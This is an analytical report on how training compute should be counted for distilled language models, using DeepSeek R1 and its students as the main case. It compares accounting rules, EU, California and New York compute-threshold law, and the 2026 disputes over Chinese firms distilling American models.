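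The reasoning samples that DeepSeek kept contain about 4.1 billion tokens, which a model of R1's size could write with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The data-creation figure in the table is about 20 times as large. Rejected answers, slow generation and V3's grading could account for the difference, but DeepSeek hasn't published how many answers it rejected.

The total also includes a little compute that can't have affected the students, because the last part of R1's 41,000 hours came after R1-Dev2, the earlier checkpoint that generated the reasoning samples. It leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model and the research that led to V3. None of this changes the full count much, since V3-Base's pretraining makes up about nine-tenths of it.

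### One teacher, three students

The next table applies all four counts to the 32B student and to the smallest and largest of the six. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) confirms the figure of 18 trillion pretraining tokens. The smallest student started from a maths model that the Qwen team had trained further on over a trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025), so the table counts 19 trillion for its base. For the Llama model, the table assumes the commonly reported 15 trillion. The shared count divides R1's training equally among the six students.

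| Count | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Student-only | 0.05–0.07% | 0.05–0.07% | 0.06–0.09% |
| Generation | 3.7% | 0.24% | 0.17% |
| Full | 2,110% | 105% | 57% |
| Shared | 355% | 18% | 10% |

Counting only the student's compute gives almost the same ratio for all three students, because the student's size cancels out. R1's compute doesn't cancel, so including it changes the ratio more for smaller students. V3-Base's pretraining alone took about 19 times as much compute as pretraining the 1.5B student's base model, and about half as much as pretraining the 70B student's.

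### The verdict depends on the rule

The 32B student is far below the 15% threshold of Pistillo and Villalobos by the student-only and generation counts, just above it at 18% by the shared count, and at seven times the threshold by the full count. If DeepSeek had trained eight students instead of six, the shared count would have been 13%, below the threshold, although the 32B student would have had the same weights and abilities.

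A rule with this property can't measure what a particular student gained. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so m has no final value. Each time anyone trains another student from R1, the shared count falls for all the earlier students.

DeepSeek could instead divide the compute in proportion to each base model's pretraining compute. Every student would then have a ratio of about 28%, compared with 355% for the 1.5B student and 10% for the 70B student under equal division. Or it could spread R1's training compute over all the tokens R1 writes. If R1 wrote a trillion tokens over its lifetime, mostly for users, the 4.1 billion in the reasoning samples would carry 0.4% of its training compute, and the 32B student's ratio would be well under 1%. All of these methods are defensible as accounting, but the choice between them has nothing to do with what the student learned.

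The full count doesn't have this problem. It also explains a puzzling result from DeepSeek's experiment, in which the distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning despite using less student-side compute. With generation included, the two ratios are 0.24% and roughly 0.3%, too close to predict which model would do better. When R1's training is also included, the distilled model had more than 300 times as much compute behind it as the reinforcement-learning run, and the ratio test predicts the observed result.

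But the full count overstates what the student received. When the base's own pretraining is added to the teacher's compute, the total is about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 1.5B student and 7.1 × 10²⁴ for the 32B student. These totals differ by less than a factor of two, yet the large student's AIME score was two and a half times the small one's. Most of R1's compute also went into general pretraining, and hardly any of R1's factual knowledge passed to its students. The full count is best read as an upper bound on the compute that contributed to the student. A full count of 105% gives no reason to expect a small gain, but it doesn't mean that distillation was worth a second pretraining run.

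### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues built the choice between these counts into their formula for the total compute of distillation:

C ≈ 3F(Nₛ)Dₛ + F(Nₜ)(a·Dₛ + b·3Dₜ)

Here F(N) is the number of operations a model with N parameters needs to process one token, roughly 2N. The team used a more exact expression because attention takes a large share of the work in small models. Nₛ and Nₜ are the sizes of the student and the teacher, Dₛ is the number of tokens the student trains on, and Dₜ is the number used to pretrain the teacher. Setting the switch a to 1 includes the teacher's work in producing token probabilities for the student, and setting the switch b to 1 includes the teacher's pretraining.

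Suppose a developer trains a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using a teacher with 3 billion parameters that was itself pretrained on 60 billion. With F(N) = 2N, the totals are:

| a | b | Situation | Total (10²¹ FLOP) | Ordinary training it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The teacher and its outputs already exist | 0.60 | 100 billion tokens |
| 1 | 0 | The teacher exists, but the developer has to run it | 1.20 | 200 billion tokens |
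| 0 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher and stores its outputs for reuse | 1.68 | 280 billion tokens |
| 1 | 1 | The developer trains and runs a teacher for one student | 2.28 | 380 billion tokens |

Setting both switches to 0 gives the numerator of the student-only count, and setting both to 1 gives the numerator of the full count. The switches can also take values in between. For example, b = 1/6 gives the shared count for six students.

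The last column shows how many tokens of ordinary text the same model could be trained on with the compute that distillation uses. To be worthwhile, distillation has to produce a better model than that training would. If the teacher already exists, the comparison is with training on 200 billion tokens. If the developer has to train the teacher for this one student, it is with 380 billion. If ten students share the teacher's training, the figure falls to 218 billion for each, close to what it would be if the teacher's compute were not counted.

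Busbridge and colleagues found that distilling a teacher into a single student never saves enough compute to offset the teacher's pretraining. They argue that this is expected, because otherwise training a second model first would use a fixed amount of compute better than training the student directly on the data.

If we leave out the teacher's compute, ordinary training needs more compute to match distillation when the student is larger. Ordinary training eventually catches up because, with enough data, it can reach the best loss the model's size allows, while distillation also depends on having the right teacher.

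The law also gives the best way to divide a compute budget that has to cover both the teacher and the student. The teacher should be only slightly larger than the student, because a larger one takes more compute to run on every training token. Any further compute for improving the teacher should go to training it on more data. For a student of up to about 3 billion parameters and a small budget (around 10²¹ FLOP), most of the compute should go to pretraining the teacher. For a student above 10 billion parameters and a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, the compute should be split about equally between pretraining the teacher, running it and training the student.

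DeepSeek, by contrast, built R1 as a product in its own right, and the students were a by-product. Nobody would design a teacher that takes 21 times its student's pretraining compute just to produce one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Busbridge and colleagues expect distillation to be worthwhile when, as here, the teacher was built for its own use.

Their numbers don't apply directly to R1's students, however, because they measured loss in pretraining, while DeepSeek fine-tuned finished models and measured how many problems those models solved. In pretraining, a developer can nearly always get more ordinary text instead of distilling. But web pages contain few worked solutions like R1's, so the realistic alternative for Qwen2.5-32B was reinforcement learning, and no scaling law yet compares distillation with reinforcement learning.

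### Compute that appears twice

The full count assumes that the teacher's compute is separate from everything else on the bill. In DeepSeek's case the models taught one another.

V3, the chat model built on V3-Base, helped to train R1 by rewriting early traces, grading answers and supplying general samples. But V3 had already learned from an internal model of the R1 type. DeepSeek trained expert models for subjects such as maths and code, partly on that model's answers, and used the experts' best solutions to fine-tune V3. In a test on an older model, V2.5, data from this process raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and roughly doubled the length of the answers. V2.5 also wrote V3's training data for creative writing and simple questions.

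V3 and R1 both contributed to the students' data. V3's complete training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and R1's, including its base, took 2.930 million. Both figures include V3-Base's pretraining, so adding them counts it twice and gives 5.7 million hours, or a full count of 204% for the 32B student. Counting every training run once gives 2.935 million hours and a full count of 105%, because V3's own fine-tuning adds only 5,000 hours to R1's total.

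Counting each run once is therefore the right rule, but it requires a list of the runs. DeepSeek's cost table for V3 omits the internal R1 model, the expert models and V2.5. A checkpoint can only learn from earlier checkpoints, so the chain of teachers must end, but an outsider can't trace it all the way back.

The overlap matters most when the teacher and the student come from the same base. R1-Dev3 and the teacher that generated most of its training samples both started from V3-Base. The full count for R1-Dev3 would be about 110%, nearly all of it pretraining that is already in the denominator. The teacher differed from the base only by R1's later training, which used about 5% as much compute as the base. Before the ratio is computed, T should therefore exclude any training run that the student's base also went through.

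### Teachers behind the base model

The denominator can also leave out teachers' compute. The Qwen team used two of its older models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write part of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, particularly in maths, code and general knowledge. Other Qwen2 models scored the quality of the training text and sorted it by subject, so that the team could use less text from online shopping and social media and more from science and technology. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes extensive use of maths data written by Qwen2-Math in training the models that became DeepSeek's two smallest students.

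Qwen2.5-32B was thus partly a distilled model before DeepSeek touched it, and a consistent full count has to include its teachers as well. Qwen2's pretraining data came to 7 trillion tokens, so a model with 72 billion parameters took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding that to the denominator changes the results a great deal:

| Full count | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| R1's training in the numerator only | 2,110% | 105% |
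| Qwen2-72B's training also in the denominator | 113% | 56% |

The figure for the 1.5B student falls from 21 times its base's compute to about equal to it. Neither figure is wrong, but a comparison is lopsided if it counts R1's compute toward the student and doesn't count Qwen2's toward the base. Even the second row leaves out the extra maths training for Qwen2-Math and the compute for generating and scoring the data. If a 7-billion-parameter model had processed all 18 trillion tokens once to score them, that alone would have added 7% to the pretraining compute of Qwen2.5-32B.

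*DeepSeek-R1* states that V3-Base's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also credits the large amount of maths and code in the data, including written-out reasoning, with enabling V3-Base to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select. Some of R1's ability may therefore depend on OpenAI's compute. Nobody can quantify this, because the answers are scattered across the web and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train its models.

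Developers now generate such text on a much larger scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the model, which Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If the generating model used as many parameters per token as Trinity Large, generating the text would have added about 16% to the pretraining compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. Epoch's own figures for training compute exclude such generation, so a ratio with one of those figures as its denominator already leaves out some of the teachers' compute.

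Model-written text varies in how much of the teacher's capability it carries. About 6.5 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens were web text that a model had rephrased, so most of the content came from the original pages. A worked solution to a new problem depends much more on the model that wrote it. A FLOP count doesn't reflect this difference, because it is based only on the model's size and the number of tokens.

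### Is a finished teacher a sunk cost?

One could object that all this bookkeeping is beside the point. R1 exists. Training one more student on its traces adds nothing to the compute that DeepSeek spent on R1, and abandoning the student would recover none of it. Economists call this a sunk cost and advise people to ignore it when they decide what to do next. By this argument, the student-only count is right for anyone who downloads published traces, and the generation count is right for anyone who has to run the teacher. (Someone who buys a commercial model's answers pays the seller's price, which needn't track compute at all.)

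This argument is correct about cost. The few thousand dollars of student-side compute determine who could afford to make DeepSeek's 32B student from published traces. Including the millions spent training R1 would make distillation look unaffordable for people who can easily do it.

The ratio test, however, uses the ratio as evidence of how much a model can gain, and the compute behind a set of traces affects the student in the same way whether someone spent it last year or will spend it tomorrow. If the teacher's compute is left out of the ratio because it has already been spent, the student still benefits from it, so a low ratio is weaker evidence of a small gain.

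The sunk-cost argument also applies only to teachers that already exist. The Qwen2.5-Math report came out in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Anyone assessing those base models at release could not have treated R1's training compute as sunk, because R1 wasn't finished. They could not safely have left that compute out either, because the base models' weights would still be in circulation when R1 came out.

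## What reporting standards and laws count

A law with a compute threshold must specify what compute counts, so that developers can tell whether a model exceeds it. The leading standards all count the compute used to update the student's weights but not the compute used to train the teacher. They differ mainly in how they treat the compute the teacher uses to generate the data.

Most of the rules on what to count come from four sources. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Epoch AI has a convention for its own estimates. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed rules in a study for the European Commission's research centre, and their study has the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, as Heim and Koessler's paper. The Commission then set out its own rules in its *Guidelines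 on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which define training compute more broadly for models that may pose systemic risk than for ordinary models.

| Does it count? | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI | Erben and colleagues | EU, ordinary models | EU, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the data | Not addressed | No | Only if the data depend on the student's current state | No | Yes, if the data are private |
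| Rejected samples | Not addressed | No | Not for reusable data | No | Yes, if the data are private |
| Training the teacher | Not addressed | No | No, by their two tests | No | No |
| Exception for open teachers | None | None | None | None | None, but public data are exempt |

### The industry standard

A Frontier Model Forum brief recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It excludes operations that a developer repeats only to save memory, as well as the compute for discarded versions of a model. It treats models that were not trained together as separate, such as a chat model and the safety filter that works alongside it. The brief doesn't mention distillation or generated data.

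A developer could read the rule on discarded versions as covering a teacher. The Forum justifies the rule by saying that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from those versions. This reasoning is hard to apply to R1-Dev2, the checkpoint that generated DeepSeek's reasoning samples. R1-Dev2 looks like a discarded version because DeepSeek went back to V3-Base before training R1 on those samples, so R1 didn't inherit R1-Dev2's weights. But R1 was trained on hundreds of thousands of R1-Dev2's answers.

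This took at most about 1.5% of the compute used to pretrain V3-Base. But a developer could do the same thing on a much larger scale by training a model past a legal threshold, collecting its answers, deleting it, and reporting only the compute for a new model trained on those answers.

### When generated data count

Epoch AI's estimate for phi-4 implies that leaving out data generation misses about a fifth of the compute used for generation and training combined. Epoch mainly tracks trends, so a consistent omission does little harm. The omission matters more when someone uses an Epoch figure to judge whether a model has crossed a legal threshold that counts generation compute.

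Erben and colleagues propose counting compute that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They apply this to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took only 10¹¹ FLOP, so leaving out generation would omit more than 99% of the compute.

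R1's traces fail both tests, because other developers can reuse them and DeepSeek itself used them for six students. On-policy distillation passes, because the teacher grades text that the student being trained has just written. In Thinking Machines' experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the proposal would count the compute the teacher used for grading but not for writing, which took ten times as much. In practice a developer might report neither, because Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

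Reusability is also a poor measure of what the student model gains, because a worked solution teaches it the same thing whether one developer uses that solution or a hundred do. The criterion makes more sense as a way to limit paperwork, since a developer often can't find out how much compute went into someone else's dataset.

### The EU's two definitions

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

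For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. To check whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has to use a broader measure, cumulative training compute, which in principle includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

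Several things are exempt even under the broader definition:

- generating data that are publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell them apart from other public text
- training the "parent" model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed attempts at generating data

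The exemption for public data lets a developer lower a model's official compute without changing the model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and another 25% of that, the same share as phi-4, to generate private data. The total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. If the developer published the generated data, the official figure would be 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The guidelines do not set a deadline for making the data public.

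A developer who runs a publicly available teacher such as R1 and keeps the traces private still has to include the compute used to generate them in the cumulative figure.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

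The European Commission's web page for the guidelines gives their publication date as 18 July 2025, and the Commission has promised to revise them when practice or technology requires it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which could be a mistake for 2025 or the date of a revised edition.

### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies another company's model can become its provider under EU law. In principle, the European Commission reserves this for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes as an indication of such a change that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

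The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. Training on a billion tokens takes ten times as many operations for a model with 70 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently exceed the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

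Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. They have to use a fixed threshold instead:

- a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, for any other general-purpose model

The lower figure comes from the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission normally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose.

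A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. The rule doesn't apply to a company that continues training its own model, because the Commission treats that work as part of the same model's lifecycle.

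### The R1 students under the rule

DeepSeek made its students by modifying models from Alibaba and Meta, so they are a good test of the rule. The starting models in the table all took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which makes them ordinary general-purpose models by the Commission's compute criteria. So only compute that updates the student's parameters counts. The figures are in units of 10²² FLOP.

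| Starting model | One-third threshold | Fallback threshold | DeepSeek's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5.7 | 3.3 | 0.008–0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 115 | 3.3 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 210 | 3.3 | 0.36–0.54 |

The 32B student used roughly 460 to 700 times less compute than the one-third threshold. To reach it, DeepSeek would have had to train Qwen2.5-32B on 6 trillion tokens, nearly 1,400 times as many as its dataset contained. Counting the compute used to generate the traces would still leave all three students below the threshold, but counting R1's training as well would put them all above it.

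DeepSeek is therefore not a provider of these students under the one-third rule, although their capabilities changed greatly. The guidelines leave some room for judgement, since the ratio is only an indication of a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

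The Commission expects a modification that takes a third of the original compute to change the model significantly, which is plausible. But it gives no evidence for the other half of the rule, that smaller modifications leave the model much the same, and the R1 students are evidence against that. The 15% proposal has the same weakness.

For the 70B Llama model, the fallback threshold is about 0.5% of the original training compute instead of a third, so a modifier who can't estimate that compute reaches the threshold with a sixtieth of the fine-tuning. Because the fallback is a fixed amount of compute, it is also stricter for larger models, which the relative threshold was meant to avoid. DeepSeek's students are still below it, but fine-tuning the 70B model on about 80 billion tokens of traces would exceed it.

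A modifier below the threshold does not have to publish a summary of its training data, which can make a student's teacher harder to identify. A provider must publish one even if its model is open-source, and the summary might show that the data came from a stronger model. DeepSeek described its teacher voluntarily. Even if the rule had covered its students, DeepSeek would have had until 2 August 2027 to comply, because it released them before the duties took effect in August 2025.

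### Can developers track generation compute?

Some in the industry wanted the Commission to leave the compute used to generate data out of the count altogether. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission with no named author in the German parliament's lobby register, responds to a draft of the guidelines. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data that end up in the final training mixture, and that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and can't isolate the compute for the part they keep.

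Developers discard much of what their models generate, but the Commission's rule counts rejected samples as well as kept ones, so developers don't have to divide the compute between them. A developer that runs its own teacher can estimate the compute from the teacher's size and the number of tokens it generated.

The European Commission also allows the estimate to be off by up to 30% of the reported total, if it is the provider's best judgement. Suppose a developer estimates its generation compute at 25% of pretraining compute and the true figure is 50%. The reported total would be 1.25 times pretraining compute and the true total 1.5 times. That is an error of 20%, which is within the limit even though the generation estimate was off by a factor of two.

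The objection is stronger in other situations. A developer that buys answers from a commercial model usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has. One dataset may be used to train several models, and the guidelines don't specify whether the full compute used to generate it counts toward each one. Developers also have to distinguish rejected samples, which count, from failed experiments, which don't. If a team generates a million solutions, trains a small test model on them and abandons the whole set, the compute appears to be exempt, but if it keeps a hundred of the solutions, the compute for all million appears to count.

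FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, raised the opposite concern in the same consultation. It pointed out that distillation can greatly improve a model without anyone counting the compute behind the improvement toward that model. It also asked how to treat web pages that contain text from language models, since developers collect such pages for training. The Commission exempted public text for practical reasons, so the count omits a real source of capability.

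### Why leave out the teacher?

There are good reasons not to add a teacher's training compute to every student's total. A teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would push all of its students over the EU's threshold, including one with 1.5 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. The law would then presume that this student's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. That could be very wrong, since the smallest of the R1 students did well in maths but poorly in most other subjects. The legal duties also already apply to any teacher that is on the market.

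But leaving out the teacher's compute can greatly understate the compute behind a student. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Counting the teacher can also affect whether a student reaches a legal threshold. For the largest R1 student, the starting model's compute alone is well below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding R1's compute brings the total to 9.9 × 10²⁴, so close that the student could fall on either side, given the uncertainty in the estimates.

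The EU guidelines also count an earlier model's training compute towards a new model's cumulative total if the developer starts from the earlier model's weights, but not if the developer only trains the new model on its answers. The 32B student's total therefore includes all of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining compute and none of R1's, though its gains in reasoning came from R1's traces.

This gives companies a reason to keep a large teacher to themselves. A company could train a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, use it only internally, and sell a student trained with 5 × 10²⁴. The student would stay below the threshold unless generating its training data took a great deal of compute. Distilling a product from a larger model is already normal practice. Epoch AI notes that Meta made its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models this way.

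The EU has two possible remedies. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. It also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Using a teacher model to write training data for a commercial student might count as such a process, although the Commission's guidelines don't discuss that case.

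Another solution would be to count a teacher's training only for the company that built it. The rule could exempt any teacher that everyone can download for free, except when the company using it had recently released it. That exception would stop a company from publishing a teacher just to remove it from the count. An outsider who distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-32B could then ignore R1's training and report a compute ratio well under 1%, while DeepSeek might have to report about 105% for the same student. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a regulator couldn't use the ratio to judge how capable the student is, because the two companies could produce identical weights.

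### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law has no clause on distillation and doesn't mention generated data or a teacher's training. This omission doesn't affect R1's students, because even with R1's compute included, the 70B student would reach only about a tenth of the threshold.

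The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered large models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model made by "knowledge distillation" from one of these, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. New York has since amended the act, and the distillation clause may not be in the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

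The clause's only test of the teacher was whether it was itself a frontier model, so nobody had to divide the teacher's training compute among its students or trace its own teachers. But the $5 million condition still depended on what the developer spent on the student. DeepSeek's 32B student took a few thousand dollars of computing time to train. Even if its teacher had been a frontier model under the act, the student would have been exempt unless its training had cost at least 1,400 times as much.

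## Who can obtain a stronger teacher, and at what price

A student benefits from a teacher's training compute only through the teacher's outputs, so how far someone can improve a released base model depends partly on which teachers' outputs they can get. They can run a teacher whose weights are public, download traces someone else generated, pay a company for answers from its closed model, or train their own teacher. These routes differ in price and in how strong a teacher they offer.

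### Free teachers

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight teacher, read its full reasoning traces and see its token probabilities, and nobody has to repeat its training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1.7 times what it took to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B.

Western developers use these teachers too. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, reports in his newsletter Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he expects the trend to continue because the best open models are now strong enough that a developer doesn't need Claude or GPT as a teacher. He adds that open models may be easier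 to distil from, since developers can modify them.

A developer who uses a published dataset doesn't even have to pay to run the teacher. According to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 2023 had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, more than twice as many tokens as DeepSeek used for its students. Training Qwen2.5-32B on it for one pass would give a compute ratio of 0.06%. However, the traces come from whatever teacher the publisher had at the time and cover only the questions the publisher chose.

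### What 4.3 billion tokens cost

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. Each dollar in the price of a million output tokens adds about $4,300 to the cost of a dataset the size of DeepSeek's. Prices change often, so this rule is more useful than any single price. Open and closed teachers can differ greatly in price. At R1's launch in January 2025, DeepSeek listed it at $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI listed o1 at $60, which is close to the 30-fold difference in cost that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions.

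| Teacher, at its January 2025 price | 4.3 billion tokens | If the developer keeps a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (open) | $9,400 | $38,000 |
| o1 (closed) | $258,000 | $1.03 million |

Training the 32B student would cost $2,300 to $3,400. R1's outputs would cost about three to four times as much as the training, and o1's about 75 to 110 times as much. The last column includes the cost of rejected samples. The share of one quarter is an assumption.

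The o1 figures also make the closed teacher look like a better deal than it is, because OpenAI charged buyers for o1's reasoning tokens without showing them. Javaheri and colleagues note that closed models typically return only a summary of their reasoning along with the answer. Even so, a million dollars is less than a fifth of the $5.9 million that R1's training, including its base model, would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

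A buyer also has to accept the seller's terms, which generally forbid using the outputs to build competing models. Interconnects describes the practice as a grey area and says that companies have rarely enforced the rule. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

### Teachers that stay inside the company

Large developers can use their own best models as teachers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The company decides whether and when outsiders get access to the teacher.

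Some forms of distillation are hard for outsiders to reproduce even when they can pay to use the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of codistillation, which Meta used for some Llama 4 models. The smaller model trains alongside a much larger one, on as much data. An outsider would have to buy trillions of tokens to do the same.

Withholding a model from the public seems to prevent others from distilling it, for now. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. While that lasts, a company with a private teacher can make a public base model more capable than anyone else can.

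### The 2026 dispute

The argument over closed teachers began soon after R1 came out, when OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

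Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, counted in exchanges (a request to Claude and its response). The February figures come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the later ones from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the figures are lower bounds.

| Company | Claimed in February | Claimed in September | Period of the September figure |
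|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

Lawfare describes a letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers that gives another figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. This count overlaps with the 151 million, so the two shouldn't be added. According to Anthropic, Google has published a tracker of attempts to distil closed models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies issued an advisory on 8 September accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation.

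Anthropic says that most of the companies used fraudulent accounts to access Claude, because it doesn't sell Claude in China, and that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations from data vendors. It calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to doing it covertly and without permission. Providers try to limit the practice, but Javaheri and colleagues found current defences unreliable, and Anthropic says no single safeguard is enough.

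The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the 2025 allegations, but the company had not commented publicly on OpenAI's letter by late February 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that distillation is common across the industry (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic also accused three months later. China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

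The only source here for Moonshot's defence is a personal blog post, ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. According to the post, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, without publishing any proof. Moonshot replied that the two models came out 37 days apart, too short a time to train a leading model. That is a good argument against pretraining K3 on Fable's outputs but a weak one against fine-tuning it on them, because DeepSeek could have trained its 32B student in less than a day on 100 chips. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of this shows that Moonshot used Fable 5, and the one attempt to distil Fable that Anthropic describes in September was by Zhipu.

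### What exchange counts can show

The counts come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It sells the model in question and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips. Even if the counts are exactly right, they would show that a company had large-scale access to a strong teacher but provide little evidence of how much its models gained.

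Exchanges vary in length, and Epoch AI uses Lambert's suggested average of about 10,000 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report come to 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of the dataset that DeepSeek made with R1. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 1.5 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. If the average were 1,000 tokens, both totals would be a tenth as large.

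The companies did not use every exchange as training data either, though a single total covers them all. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million requests to clean up text it had already collected. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning, where the student learns from the score and not from Claude's solutions.

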